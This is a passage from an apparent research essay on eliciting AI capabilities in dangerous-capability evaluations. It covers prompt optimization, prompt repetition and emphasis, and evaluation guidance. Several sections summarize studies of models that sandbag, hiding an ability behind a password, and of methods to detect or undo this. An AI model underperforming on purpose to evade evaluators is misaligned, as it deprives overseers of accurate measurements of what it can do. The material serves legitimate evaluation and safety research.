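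In a separate experiment, Mitra and Mahmud deliberately gave the optimizer access to the test questions. Accuracy on 64 hearsay questions rose from 68.8% to 73.4% when the optimizer had no access to them, and to 95.3% when it used them as feedback. The 95.3% score is therefore very little evidence of how well the model understands hearsay.

An optimizer can also write the answers into the prompt. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports that nearly half the words of its winning prompt were a memorized answer key. The key didn't improve this agent's results, even on the training questions it came from. A tester could not have detected the key from the scores alone, so testers should read the winning prompt before using it.

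A test set prevents selection from inflating the score only if the tester doesn't use it to choose between prompts. If the tester tries another prompt because the result was disappointing, the test set has become a development set, and the tester needs new test questions.

### Fixing the list and correcting for its length

The tester can also decide on the prompts before seeing any results. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose that evaluators register their goals, design and plan in advance, as many researchers in medicine and psychology already do. Evaluators can change the plan later if they record and justify the change. Carro and colleagues mainly worry that developers will report only flattering results. Registration would also stop a developer from trying one of ten planned prompts on a dangerous task, getting a low score and skipping the rest.

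A fixed list lets readers know how many prompts were compared, so they can correct for the inflation that remains if the tester reports the highest score. If a tester compares each of ten useless prompts with the plain prompt at the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05, and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is about 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.005 for ten.

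Most of Greenblatt's significant results remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Of the 21 models tested on competition problems with one copy of the problem and with five, 14 showed a significant difference at the 0.05 level. When the threshold is divided by 21, 11 still do, including Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The three that no longer do are Opus 3, GPT-4.1 and Haiku 3.5. The correction is strict, so a model that fails it may still have benefited from the extra copies, as Opus 3 probably did.

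Choosing the number of copies hardly inflated these results either. Greenblatt picked five after a larger set of runs on Anthropic's models, but Opus 4.5 scored almost the same with three, five or ten copies. For Google's models and most of OpenAI's, the choice was based on results from other companies' models, so chance variation in their own scores didn't affect it.

Publishing every prompt's score helps readers as much as any correction, because the top score or the average alone doesn't show how much the scores vary. If ten equally good prompts have correlated results, as in the earlier example, their scores on 100 questions should have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. A spread that small gives no reason to think any prompt is better than another. If the standard deviation is eight points, some prompts are almost certainly better, and the tester should confirm the best ones on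 new questions.

### How much fixed prompts understate a model

A tester could avoid selecting among prompts by using one standard prompt for every model, as many public leaderboards do, but that prompt may suit some models badly.

*Structured Prompting Enables More Robust Evaluation of Language Models* (Gaus, Aali and colleagues, 2025) estimates the size of this problem for HELM, Stanford's widely used evaluation framework. The study tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and o3-mini on seven benchmarks, four of them medical. Besides HELM's fixed prompt, it used a plain template, the same template with a request for written reasoning, and two automatic optimizers. One optimizer searched for helpful worked examples and the other also rewrote the instructions, both without access to the test questions.

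The three methods with written reasoning scored about four percentage points higher than the fixed prompt on average. The gain was about five points for the three models without built-in reasoning and two for o3-mini. Nearly all of it came from the reasoning rather than from searching for a better prompt. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, accuracy was 64.6% with HELM's prompt, 64.9% with the plain template, 68.5% with written reasoning and 68.6% with the optimizers.

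Gaus and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If a model's answer depends only on the question and the reasoning it has written, the prompt can affect the answer only through the reasoning, so the answers from two prompts can't differ more than the reasoning does. This limits the prompt's effect but doesn't show that the effect is small. Two prompts could lead to very different reasoning, so the measured scores are better evidence of the effect's size.

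The study also reports that model rankings changed on three of the seven benchmarks. These rankings use each model's highest score across the prompting methods on the test questions, so they include some selection inflation. The four-point average avoids this inflation because it uses the mean of the three methods.

| Benchmark | Model | HELM's prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 | 80.6 |
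| | o3-mini | 77.1 | 78.4 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o | 81.1 | 90.7 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| MedCalc-Bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0 | 35.3 |
| | o3-mini | 34.0 | 34.7 |

Most of these scores have a margin of error of two to three points, so no model went from clearly ahead to clearly behind. The changes in the gaps between models are more important. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical calculations from patient notes, Claude scored 13 points lower with the fixed prompt than a model it could match with a different prompt.

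Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, found larger changes in rankings. They optimized the prompt separately for each of five unnamed models from 2024 and tested the models on three public benchmarks and five business tasks from the software company SAP. They compared the rankings before and after optimization with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order, −1 if every pair reverses and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Optimizing the instructions gave an average tau of 0.23 over the eight tasks, which means that roughly four of the ten pairs of models switched places. Optimizing instructions and worked examples together gave 0.36 on the three public benchmarks.

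The best score rose on every task, but some models did worse with their optimized prompts. The study probably overstates how unstable the rankings are, because models with nearly equal scores can switch places by chance, and the researchers did not repeat the optimization to measure this. They also did not test reasoning models, which gained the least from a better prompt in the HELM study.

### Why optimized prompts often don't transfer

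Studies from 2026 suggest that reusing one good prompt often fails, and that the search for one may not find a better prompt at all. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, ran six optimization methods on four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, three times each. In 49% of the 72 runs, the optimized prompt scored below the plain one on new questions. With only 20 training questions, luck largely decided which prompt won, and some methods scored up to 5.6 points higher in training than on the test.

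The exception was HelpSteer2, where the model had to grade responses using a rubric and a fixed output format. All six methods improved Haiku's score over the plain prompt, by up to 6.8 points. Haiku could produce the required structure but didn't do so by default, so the optimizers could raise its score by finding prompts that elicited that structure. On Amazon's Nova Lite, only one of the six methods helped on this task, but four helped on another task where one had helped Haiku.

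The paper suggests trying 10 to 20 prompts on 20 questions before optimizing, and continuing only if the best one beats the plain prompt by more than two points. This check worked on the paper's four tasks, but it would be unreliable for questions scored only as right or wrong. By the formula above, the best of ten equally good prompts would score about nine points too high on 20 such questions, even with a correlation of 0.7.

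Some prompts optimized for one model also help others. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt optimized for a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.5% to 17.6%. But whether a prompt transferred depended on the pair of models.

Optimized prompts transfer poorly partly because optimizers add rules for individual training questions. *TextReg* (2026) describes how prompts grow longer and narrower in this way and then do worse on other kinds of data. Likewise, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues found in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* that prompts tuned to give models more control over their written reasoning transferred poorly to unseen types of instruction.

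Another reason is that the same kind of edit may help on one task and hurt on another. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, analyzed 2,095 steps in which an optimizer changed a prompt. Adding phrases such as "make sure to" or "remember to" was associated with a drop of about 10 points on mathematics problems, relative to other edits. Requests to be brief or simple were associated with a drop of about 8 points on logic problems, perhaps because they discouraged the model from working step by step. Edits that encouraged the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with a gain of about 6 points on tasks that required following a sequence.

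Gong and Wen warn against treating these associations as causal. An optimizer may add "make sure to" because the prompt is already failing. Most of the mathematics result also came from one dataset. The study also shows why correcting for many comparisons matters. In its main analysis of 60 combinations of edit and task, 11 were significant at 0.05, but only two remained significant after the correction.

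Repeating a question or moving it to the end leaves less room for this kind of overfitting, because neither change is based on particular questions. An evaluator can therefore use the same short list of such changes for every model. But the evaluator should test the list on a new development set each time, because a change that helped the previous model may not help the next one.

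## What emphasis misses and stronger elicitation finds

A model may have an ability even if repeating, reordering or capitalizing parts of the prompt doesn't raise its score. Suppose a tester asks a model to find a flaw in a program, and it fails however the prompt is arranged. The model may have overlooked a sentence about what input the program accepts. It may have had too few tokens to work through the problem, declined to answer, or had no way to run the program. It may also have found the flaw and given a wrong answer on purpose. In each case, it gets the same score as a model that can't find the flaw.

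Emphasis is a natural remedy when a model overlooks a sentence in the prompt, but it does little for other causes of failure. Repetition can add a little computation, and a claim of authority may reduce refusals. However, no wording can replace a missing tool, and a prompt can ask a model to stop underperforming but can't force it to.

There is a mathematical reason to expect some of these gaps to persist. An agent scaffold can run a search by trying one path after another and recording what it has tried. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model that writes only a little reasoning can't always reproduce such a search. The proof assumes that circuits of fixed depth can't solve certain search problems, such as finding whether a path connects two points in a network. Repeating a prompt makes the input longer but adds no layers, so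 it wouldn't remove this limit. The theorem concerns problems that can grow without bound, so it doesn't identify which questions on a real test such a model can't answer. In the paper's experiments, though, models trained to match a scaffolded model of their own size still performed worse than it did.

### Models that hide an ability behind a password

Password-locked models let researchers test an elicitation method on a hidden ability they already know about. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and to copy a much weaker model when it didn't. In the programming experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate the poor code of one with 1 billion. The hidden ability is the difference between the locked model's scores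 with and without the password, and the researchers tried to recover it without using the password.

Fine-tuning recovered most of the hidden ability. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on a single good solution was often enough. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries little information. Training on solutions from a weak model recovered only part of the ability, however many solutions the researchers used. Training on one group of problems usually unlocked the others too, sometimes even when they had a different password.

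The researchers also tried reinforcement learning for cases where they had no good solutions to train on but could reward correct answers. It worked well for programming and for criticizing code, but less well for mathematics, because the locked model rarely found a correct solution to reward.

None of these experiments tested repetition, order or capitals. Greenblatt and colleagues also consider their models poorly suited to judging prompting methods, because they made no special effort to build locks that resist prompting.

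In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal states while it runs. They tested these methods on ordinary password-locked models and on a more resistant kind made with circuit breaking, which retrains a model so that its internal states move away from their original values when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, while steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. The paper's abstract gives no separate results for repetition, order or capitals, so it doesn't show whether emphasis alone would have been enough.

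### A game of finding the underperformers

Locked models can also stand in for models that sandbag. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and another had to work out which were underperforming. Two of them were: Cedar, which did worse on many tests unless its password preceded the prompt, and Oak, which did worse only on capture-the-flag exercises, where a model uses software tools to find a hidden piece of text in a computer system. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had odd habits, such as using double negatives, meant to mislead the second team.

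Oak's password was two-space indentation in the descriptions of its tools. It solved 41% of the exercises with this layout and 28% with the usual four spaces. A change with no information about the task can therefore uncover a hidden ability, but the first team had trained this exact link into the model, and a tester would have had to find it by chance. Some of Oak's failures also resembled a prompt artifact, because it often wrote "function" where the tool software expected "name". The team noted that more tolerant software might have eliminated the gap.

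The testers tried 16 additions to the models' instructions. Five urged effort or raised the stakes, including one that promised 1,000 points for a correct answer and a deduction of 10,000 for obvious sandbagging. Others claimed an administrator's authority, assigned the role of a famous scientist, or quoted psalms. The testers reasoned that irrelevant text should not help an honest model, so any improvement would be suspicious.

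Some honest models improved with such text anyway. Cedar improved less than Llama-3.1-8B, a small honest model used for comparison. An eight-point rise led the testers to suspect Oak on the right task, but they also suspected all three honest models. A later analysis found that average gains did not differ significantly between tasks where a model was sandbagging and tasks where it was not. Several prompts contained words in capitals, but the study did not test capitals, repetition or order separately.

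Fine-tuning on one correct solution per test worked much better. It raised Cedar's scores above those it reached with its password. It would also have raised Oak's score on the capture-the-flag exercises by 35 points, but the testers ran out of time to try it on Oak. Oak's password raised that score by only 13 points, so much of the 35-point gain didn't come from undoing sandbagging. The gains are also somewhat inflated because the method kept whichever training checkpoint scored highest on the evaluation itself.

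One honest model gained 10 points on hard science questions from the same treatment. A large gain therefore shows that the earlier score was too low, but it doesn't show whether the model was deliberately underperforming. Even when the testers could fine-tune the models, they classified only two of the five correctly, up from one.

The solution also had to come from the right task. Training Cedar on one test usually raised its scores on the others, but training Oak on other tests barely changed its scores on the capture-the-flag exercises. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help either, although it had worked in some earlier studies.

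### Detecting underperformance from answers

A model's wrong answers can show that it knows the right ones. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method that psychologists use to detect feigned impairment. Someone who doesn't know the answers to forced-choice questions will score near chance, so someone who scores far below chance must know enough to avoid the right answers. On 200 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 50 correct answers, and would give 30 or fewer less than once in a thousand tests.

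Small models told to underperform did not show this sign. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) instead examined which answer letters they chose. Three models answered 2,000 ten-option questions with and without an instruction to underperform, with the options in their original order and in a rotated one. Only Llama 3 8B clearly complied, with its accuracy falling from 38.0% to 21.7%. When told to underperform, it chose E for 51.2% of its answers in the original order and 49.9% in the rotated order. In the rotated order, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct option was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. If it had ignored the content of the options, it would have been right only about half the time at E, so it was probably still using some of its knowledge.

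Rotating the options changed the model's honest score by only 0.2 points. Reordering can therefore help detect underperformance even when it doesn't raise the score. But a model that can't answer the questions and defaults to one letter would produce much the same pattern. Cacioli could compare the suspicious answers with honest ones from the same model, which an evaluator often can't do. The pattern comes from a single small model following a very explicit instruction, and a more capable model might not show it.

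More capable models may be more prone to underperform when told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes an experiment that gave models a target score to hit. The models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to such instructions.

### Restoring the ability from inside

The newest results come from editing a model's internal states. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) made three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters underperform on school science questions, using a prompt or one of three kinds of training. They recorded each model's internal states on 40 questions, both when it answered honestly and when it underperformed. The average difference between the two is a direction that tracks whether the model is underperforming. On other questions,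 they then moved the underperforming model's state at a single layer along that direction to its average for honest answers.

They measured recovery as the share of the lost accuracy that the edit restored:

(edited − locked) / (honest − locked).

If a model scores 90% when it answers honestly, 20% when locked and 87% after the edit, the edit has recovered 67 of the 70 lost points, or 96%. The median recovery for the prompted, fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained locks was also 96%, and the edit restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs. The model first marks the question as one to get wrong and selects an answer a few layers later, so an edit works only between those two steps.

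No single-layer edit worked on circuit-broken models, where training had changed the whole internal state across many layers. Tan and colleagues restored these models' full ability by storing the intermediate results from processing the password and inserting them into runs without the password. Both methods require researchers to have seen the model in an honest condition, so they are better suited to studying a known lock than to finding an unsuspected one.

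### How the gains compare

For ordinary models, the gains from stronger methods depend heavily on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, which contains very hard mathematics problems, and by 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. The study counted a task as solved if any submission was right, so only users who can check answers would get the full gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each one was correct, and 9.3 points when it was not.

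Raising the token budget on that exam from the usual 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points. Nearly doubling an already large budget on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro added only 0.3 points. On a separate set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models tested were still improving as they approached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores at that limit understate what they can do.

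*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on tasks that require web searches and file reading. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 14 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, or 28 points higher when runs affected by a software fault were excluded. The gap for GPT-5.5 was 6 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool, so some of the difference may come from the tools.

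*Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lin and colleagues measured the effect of each part of an agent's software separately. Long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points, tools by 3.3, and middleware (the code that connects the parts) by 2.2. Changing only the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, lowered it by 2.3.

The table sets these results beside some from earlier experiments.

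| Change | Test | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt in capitals | MMLU-Pro, seven small models | −0.6 |
| Five copies of the problem, no written reasoning | Competition mathematics, Opus 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Written reasoning | Same problems, Opus 4.5 | 45.4 |
| Long-term memory | Agent tested by Lin and colleagues | 5.6 |
| Best instead of worst of three scaffolds | Harder GAIA tasks, five models | 6 to 20 |
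| Larger token budget | Five benchmarks, six models | 0.3 to 11.9 |
| Repeated submissions | Same benchmarks and models | 6.4 to 17.3 |
| Fine-tuning on one solution | Capture-the-flag exercises, Oak | 35 |

These figures can't be ranked exactly because the models, tests and starting points differ. Written reasoning raised scores by 45 points on multi-step problems, but by only about four on average in the study of HELM's benchmarks. Oak's gain is unusually large partly because its makers had trained it to fail.

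Researchers disagree about whether stronger models gain less from scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), capable models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones, and the scaffolds helped less when the model using them was stronger. Starace predicted the same pattern but didn't find it. With the faulty runs removed, the strongest Anthropic model gained most from the more structured scaffolds on the harder tasks. Perhaps a model's gain depends more on how many correctable mistakes it still makes on a particular test than on its general strength.

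### Where the five- to twentyfold figure comes from

The AI Security Institute says elicitation can improve performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. It cites no source, but the figures probably come from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), since the numbers match. That survey estimated how much more training compute developers would have needed to reach the same score without an enhancement. If a model took compute *C* to train, and a model without the enhancement would need *C*′ to match its improved score, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

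One of their examples is Toolformer, a fairly small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

Most techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Cleaner training data combined with majority voting, for example, had a gain above 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks. The survey's summary table includes two prompting techniques. Solved examples had a gain above 26 on one benchmark and less on others, and step-by-step reasoning had a gain above 9 on many. The table doesn't include capital letters, repetition or reordering. Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' results from 2023 and earlier, and had little confidence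 in any single estimate. These gains are a reason to take elicitation seriously, but they don't indicate how much emphasis can add or how much today's models would gain.

### What a null result rules out

Suppose a tester adds a line of emphasis to 200 questions, and the model correctly answers 12 that it had missed but misses 12 that it had answered correctly. Its score is unchanged, but the standard error of the difference is √24/200, or about 2.4 percentage points, so the true gain could still be nearly five points. A much larger gain from that line is unlikely for that model and test.

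If several sensible forms of emphasis fail in this way, it is less likely that the model can solve the problems but keeps overlooking something in the prompt, or that a user with no technical skill could get much more out of it just by repeating or capitalizing the question.

The other explanations remain almost as likely as before. A model that needs a debugger or a second attempt will fail with either the plain or the emphasized prompt. A null result is also weak evidence that a model is trying, because prompts that urged effort did not separate the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Cedar, one of the sandbagging models, solved 31% of the capture-the-flag exercises by default and 58% with its password. After trying all those prompts, the testers were confident that Cedar was the only one of the five models fit to deploy.

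## Whether dangerous-capability evaluations should include these changes

Evaluators have plenty of guidance on prompts, but very little of it concerns repetition, order or emphasis. The strongest requirement is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *AI Act Documents*. Companies that sign the code must elicit a model's capabilities with techniques that are at least state of the art, such as prompt engineering, tools, scaffolding, fine-tuning and extra computation. They must also match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model. The same website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is optional because companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission was due to start enforcement on August 2, 2026.

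More detailed guidance is voluntary. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, advises outside evaluators to rewrite ambiguous instructions, adapt the format to the model and record what each change did. The network warns that a poorly suited prompt shows little about what the model could do. The document leaves tests of agents to other guidance. The AI Security Institute's protocol calls for a baseline, a pilot study and an exhaustive search for prompt techniques, such as written reasoning, that could improve performance. The institute's researchers also share negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

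The US standards agency, NIST, is preparing similar advice. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a first draft, NIST AI 800-2, until the end of March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) cites the draft's passages on prompt sensitivity and on the random or systematic variation that prompt format can cause. The researchers wanted stronger advice. They had tested 14 models as agents and found that the models often coped well with technical faults such as timeouts but could fail when someone reworded a request. They recommend varying the wording of prompts and the order of data fields. Varying the order of data fields is close to a test of prompt order, but it reorders the data an agent receives rather than the prompt.

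Repetition, prompt order and emphasis don't appear in the elicitation passages of the EU code or the network's document, or in the institute's summary of its protocol. An evaluator could count them as prompt engineering, but could also follow all three documents without considering them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies disclosed about their models, and it doesn't list repetition, reordering or emphasis for any of them. Anthropic revised its prompts for some weapons-related tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 after studying the model's failures. Google reported prompt engineering for Gemini 2.5 Pro in weapons-related and cyber tests, along with 10 to 50 attempts at each cyber task. OpenAI applied prompting and scaffolding to GPT-5 "where relevant", without specifying which tests. The comparison found no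 mention of elicitation methods for the other five models, including Llama 4 and Grok 4. The comparison may omit details, though, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released newer models.

Reporting standards would not necessarily reveal such changes either. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer should disclose about chemical and biological tests. For full credit, a report has to describe how the developer designed the prompts and, if possible, include examples. It also has to give results under "major, safety-relevant variations" in the test conditions, or explain why there are none. The standard's examples of such variations are different safeguards and tools, so a developer could meet it without ever repeating a prompt.

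### A failure that fits two of METR's categories

METR's March 2024 guidelines count real failures against the model but not spurious ones, and let evaluators choose how to treat tradeoffs. They list difficulty using information from earlier in the context as a real failure.

METR calls a failure spurious if it is unrelated to the underlying capability, a small amount of training or scaffolding can remove it, and the same fix works on nearly every kind of task. Some failures to use earlier context meet this definition. Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that burying a mathematics problem in a text of 8,000 tokens worsened performance, and that repeating the problem at the end nearly eliminated the loss. A scaffold can repeat the problem automatically, whatever the subject.

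METR also gives two criteria for recognizing a spurious failure that comes from a model's habits. An attentive person without expertise can spot it, and it recurs in mostly the same direction. A model that solves the neighboring problem by mistake meets both. Anyone who compares the answer with the question can see the mistake, and it was the most common error of the older models in that study. This failure is therefore spurious by METR's criteria, even though METR's list would classify it as real.

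Whether failures are classed as real or spurious can change the score a lot. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 long-document tasks and fails another 20 because it does the wrong task. The evaluator reruns those 20 with the task restated at the end, and the model completes 12. The score is 40% if the 20 failures are classed as real and 52% if they are classed as spurious.

Repeating the whole prompt is harder to classify. It lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score on MMLU and had no effect on its long-text score at 16,000 tokens, so on some models and tasks it is more like a tradeoff. METR counts difficulty with mental arithmetic as a real failure when the model can't avoid doing it, but giving Opus 4.5 five copies of the problem removed about a quarter of its arithmetic errors, which suggests that some of them were spurious but most were real.

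An evaluator could amend METR's categories by first trying a simple prompt change on several kinds of development tasks. A failure would count as spurious only if the change works on most of them without hurting performance on the others. If the change helps on one kind of task and hurts on another, the failure would count as a tradeoff. Failures that remain after the change would count as real.

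### Cheap changes with small gains

The best argument for routinely including these changes is that they take very little compute on short questions. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning per question, 1,000 additional runs take 5 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 50 million for a single attempt at one capture-the-flag task. An attacker would need just as little compute to use these changes, and the EU code requires evaluators to match attackers' elicitation abilities.

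An argument against including these changes is that they may reveal no hidden capabilities. METR's minimum for basic elicitation already includes written reasoning, which removes most of the benefit of repeating a text prompt. Tools, larger budgets and fine-tuning have produced much bigger gains. Evaluation teams also have limited time, and the EU code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Running a repeated prompt might take an afternoon, but if the score rises, someone has to spend days working out why.

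Supporters can point out that researchers overlooked the effect of repeating prompts for 21 months after the release of Claude 3 Opus, the earliest model that gained from it in Greenblatt's tests. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to dramatically improve the model's performance. During those months, an evaluator could have honestly signed that declaration because nobody had tried repeating prompts.

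The delay in noticing the gain from repeating prompts probably did not conceal any danger from misuse, because the gain was in problems that the model had to answer immediately. An attacker would let the model reason first, which works far better than repeating the prompt. The delay mattered more for developers who monitor a model's written reasoning.

Small losses can also add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine aspects of a test setup each preserve 95% of a model's performance, together they preserve only 63%. This would be a strong reason to correct every small loss, including those from the form of the prompt, if the nine aspects were independent. The calculation assumes they are, but Gringras and Salahshoor caution that in practice one can compensate for another. Reasoning, for example, can compensate for a lack of repetition, since a model that reasons gains little from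 a second copy of a text question.

Testing more variants also produces more false alarms, and McCaslin and colleagues inadvertently show how easy these are to believe. In their invented example of a good report, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and reaches 68.8% in a run whose prompt had a slightly more academic framing. If the ten runs differed only by chance, the best would reach about 60%, so more than half of the apparent gain from the academic framing could come from picking the highest run.

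The fixed list of variants and separate set of test questions described earlier prevent most of this. They also limit the harm from variants that lower the score. If a repeated prompt does worse than the plain one, the evaluator has wasted some runs but still has the plain score. An evaluator who had replaced the plain prompt with the repeated one would not have that score, so variants should be run in addition to the plain prompt.

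On balance, the arguments favor trying a small, fixed set of these changes on short tests and far fewer on expensive ones. They don't support a long search for the most effective way to capitalize a prompt.

### What to include in each type of test

| Type of test | Include routinely | Try only in a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge | Randomly rotated options | Repetition, emphasis |
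| Immediate answers | Repeated problem, solved examples | Emphasis |
| Long context | Task restated at the end | Repetition of the whole prompt |
| Agent tasks with reasoning | Original task restated during the run | Rewording |
| Tests limited by refusals | A version trained not to refuse, a separate count of refusals | Claims of authority or urgency |

On multiple-choice tests, rotating the options is worthwhile even if it doesn't raise the score, because it stops a model's preference for one letter from distorting the result. Rotation needs no extra runs if the evaluator assigns each question one random rotation and keeps it for every prompt. Repeating the prompt is less useful when the model can reason, except perhaps on questions with images, where Zhang and colleagues found gains even with reasoning. Removing the options may be a more useful change. McCaslin and colleagues note that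 OpenAI removed them from ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, in its report on o3, to make the test harder and more realistic.

Evaluators have the most reason to repeat the problem when the model must answer immediately, because recent models from Anthropic and Google clearly did better in that setting when they saw the problem more than once. Evaluators can try repetition on either company's next model without running a pilot first, but they should also run the plain prompt to measure the difference.

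For long documents, briefly restating the task gives most of the benefit of repeating the whole prompt without doubling the input. Evaluators should do this by default, because a capable model that answers the wrong question can score close to zero, and no plausible safety margin would cover an underestimate that large.

Agent tests use so many tokens that comparing many prompts makes little sense. One extra pass through the 71 capture-the-flag tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' study could use up to 3.55 billion tokens. Building a reminder of the original task into the scaffold and leaving it there would use fewer. Rewording deserves a trial on a few tasks that need relatively few tokens, because the Princeton University researchers found that it lowered scores, though their comment doesn't give the size of the drop. They were also measuring how reliably agents work, and a model that fails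 after one rewording may already have shown the ability in another run.

If refusals lower a model's score, evaluators should test a version with fewer safeguards rather than add emphasis to the prompt. The EU code requires developers to give evaluation teams access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, and enough engineering support to find refusals that artificially lower the results. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported using helpful-only versions in 2025. Evaluators should also test the ordinary version. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI report in which the model with safeguards scored higher than the one without on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the training that removed refusals had damaged other abilities.

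### A proposed protocol

The proposed protocol below is based on the evidence on prompt changes, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It is for tests with short questions, where an extra run takes little compute. Its numbers are for a set of 500 questions, which the evaluator splits into 100 for the pilot and 400 for the final test.

1. Settle the ordinary setup first. Give the model its tools and its reasoning budget, put the question after any material it refers to, and rotate multiple-choice options. Read some responses and fix scoring errors.
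2. Write down three variants before seeing any results. The repeated variant gives the whole prompt twice. The reordered variant moves the general instructions from before the question to after it. The emphasized variant puts every "not", "only" and "except" in capitals and adds one fixed sentence asking for care.
3. Run the plain prompt and all three variants on the 100 pilot questions.
4. Drop any variant whose net gain is below three questions. Take the others to the final test, together with a sham control for each.
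5. Base the safety decision on the plain score or the best confirmed variant, whichever is higher, and publish all the scores.

The emphasized variant combines two changes to save runs. If it does well, the evaluator can test them separately afterwards. Capitalization follows a mechanical rule, so nobody's knowledge of the answers can influence which words are capitalized.

The threshold for passing the pilot is deliberately low because a false alarm only leads to more runs, whereas a variant that the evaluator drops by mistake may never be tested again. If a variant changes the result on about 15 of the 100 questions, it will pass roughly a quarter of the time if it is useless and about four times in five if it truly adds six points. With 200 questions, a variant that truly adds six points would pass nearly nine times in ten.

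The plain prompt alone takes 500 runs, 100 in the pilot and 400 in the final test. The three variants add 300 runs if none passes the pilot, 1,100 if one does, and 2,700 if all three do. This growth is a reason to keep the list of variants short.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests a different division as a rule of thumb, with 70% to 80% of the questions used for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. It adds that the absolute number of questions matters more than the percentages. An evaluator with three fixed variants has little to tune, and a final set of only 100 to 150 questions would have a margin of error of eight to ten points.

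An evaluator can skip the variants when the score with the plain prompt is far below any level of concern. In experiments with current models and short questions, repetition raised scores by at most about 20 points when models answered immediately, and by much less when they reasoned first. If a model scores 20% and the threshold is 60%, tools or fine-tuning are a better use of the evaluator's time. This exemption shouldn't apply to long documents, where restating the task can matter far more. It also shouldn't apply when the plain setup is faulty. For example, if a model scores 20% because it received only the first half of each question, the evaluator needs to fix that bug before comparing prompts.

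The evaluator should repeat the pilot for each new model, even if none of the variants worked on the previous one. A second team could also run the pilot after the main evaluation. METR suggests checking evaluators' declarations afterward by having another team try to improve the score, and the three simple variants would be an easy place to start.

### A score just below the threshold

Suppose a company has decided to add stronger safeguards if a model scores 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The 400 questions include photographs of failed experiments, and the model may reason before it answers. In the pilot, the model answered five more questions correctly when the prompt was repeated, one more when it was emphasized and one fewer when it was reordered, so only repetition was used in the final test.

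| Prompt | Correct answers | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 228 | 57.0% | 52.1% to 61.9% |
| Plain with neutral text of equal length | 231 | 57.8% | 52.9% to 62.6% |
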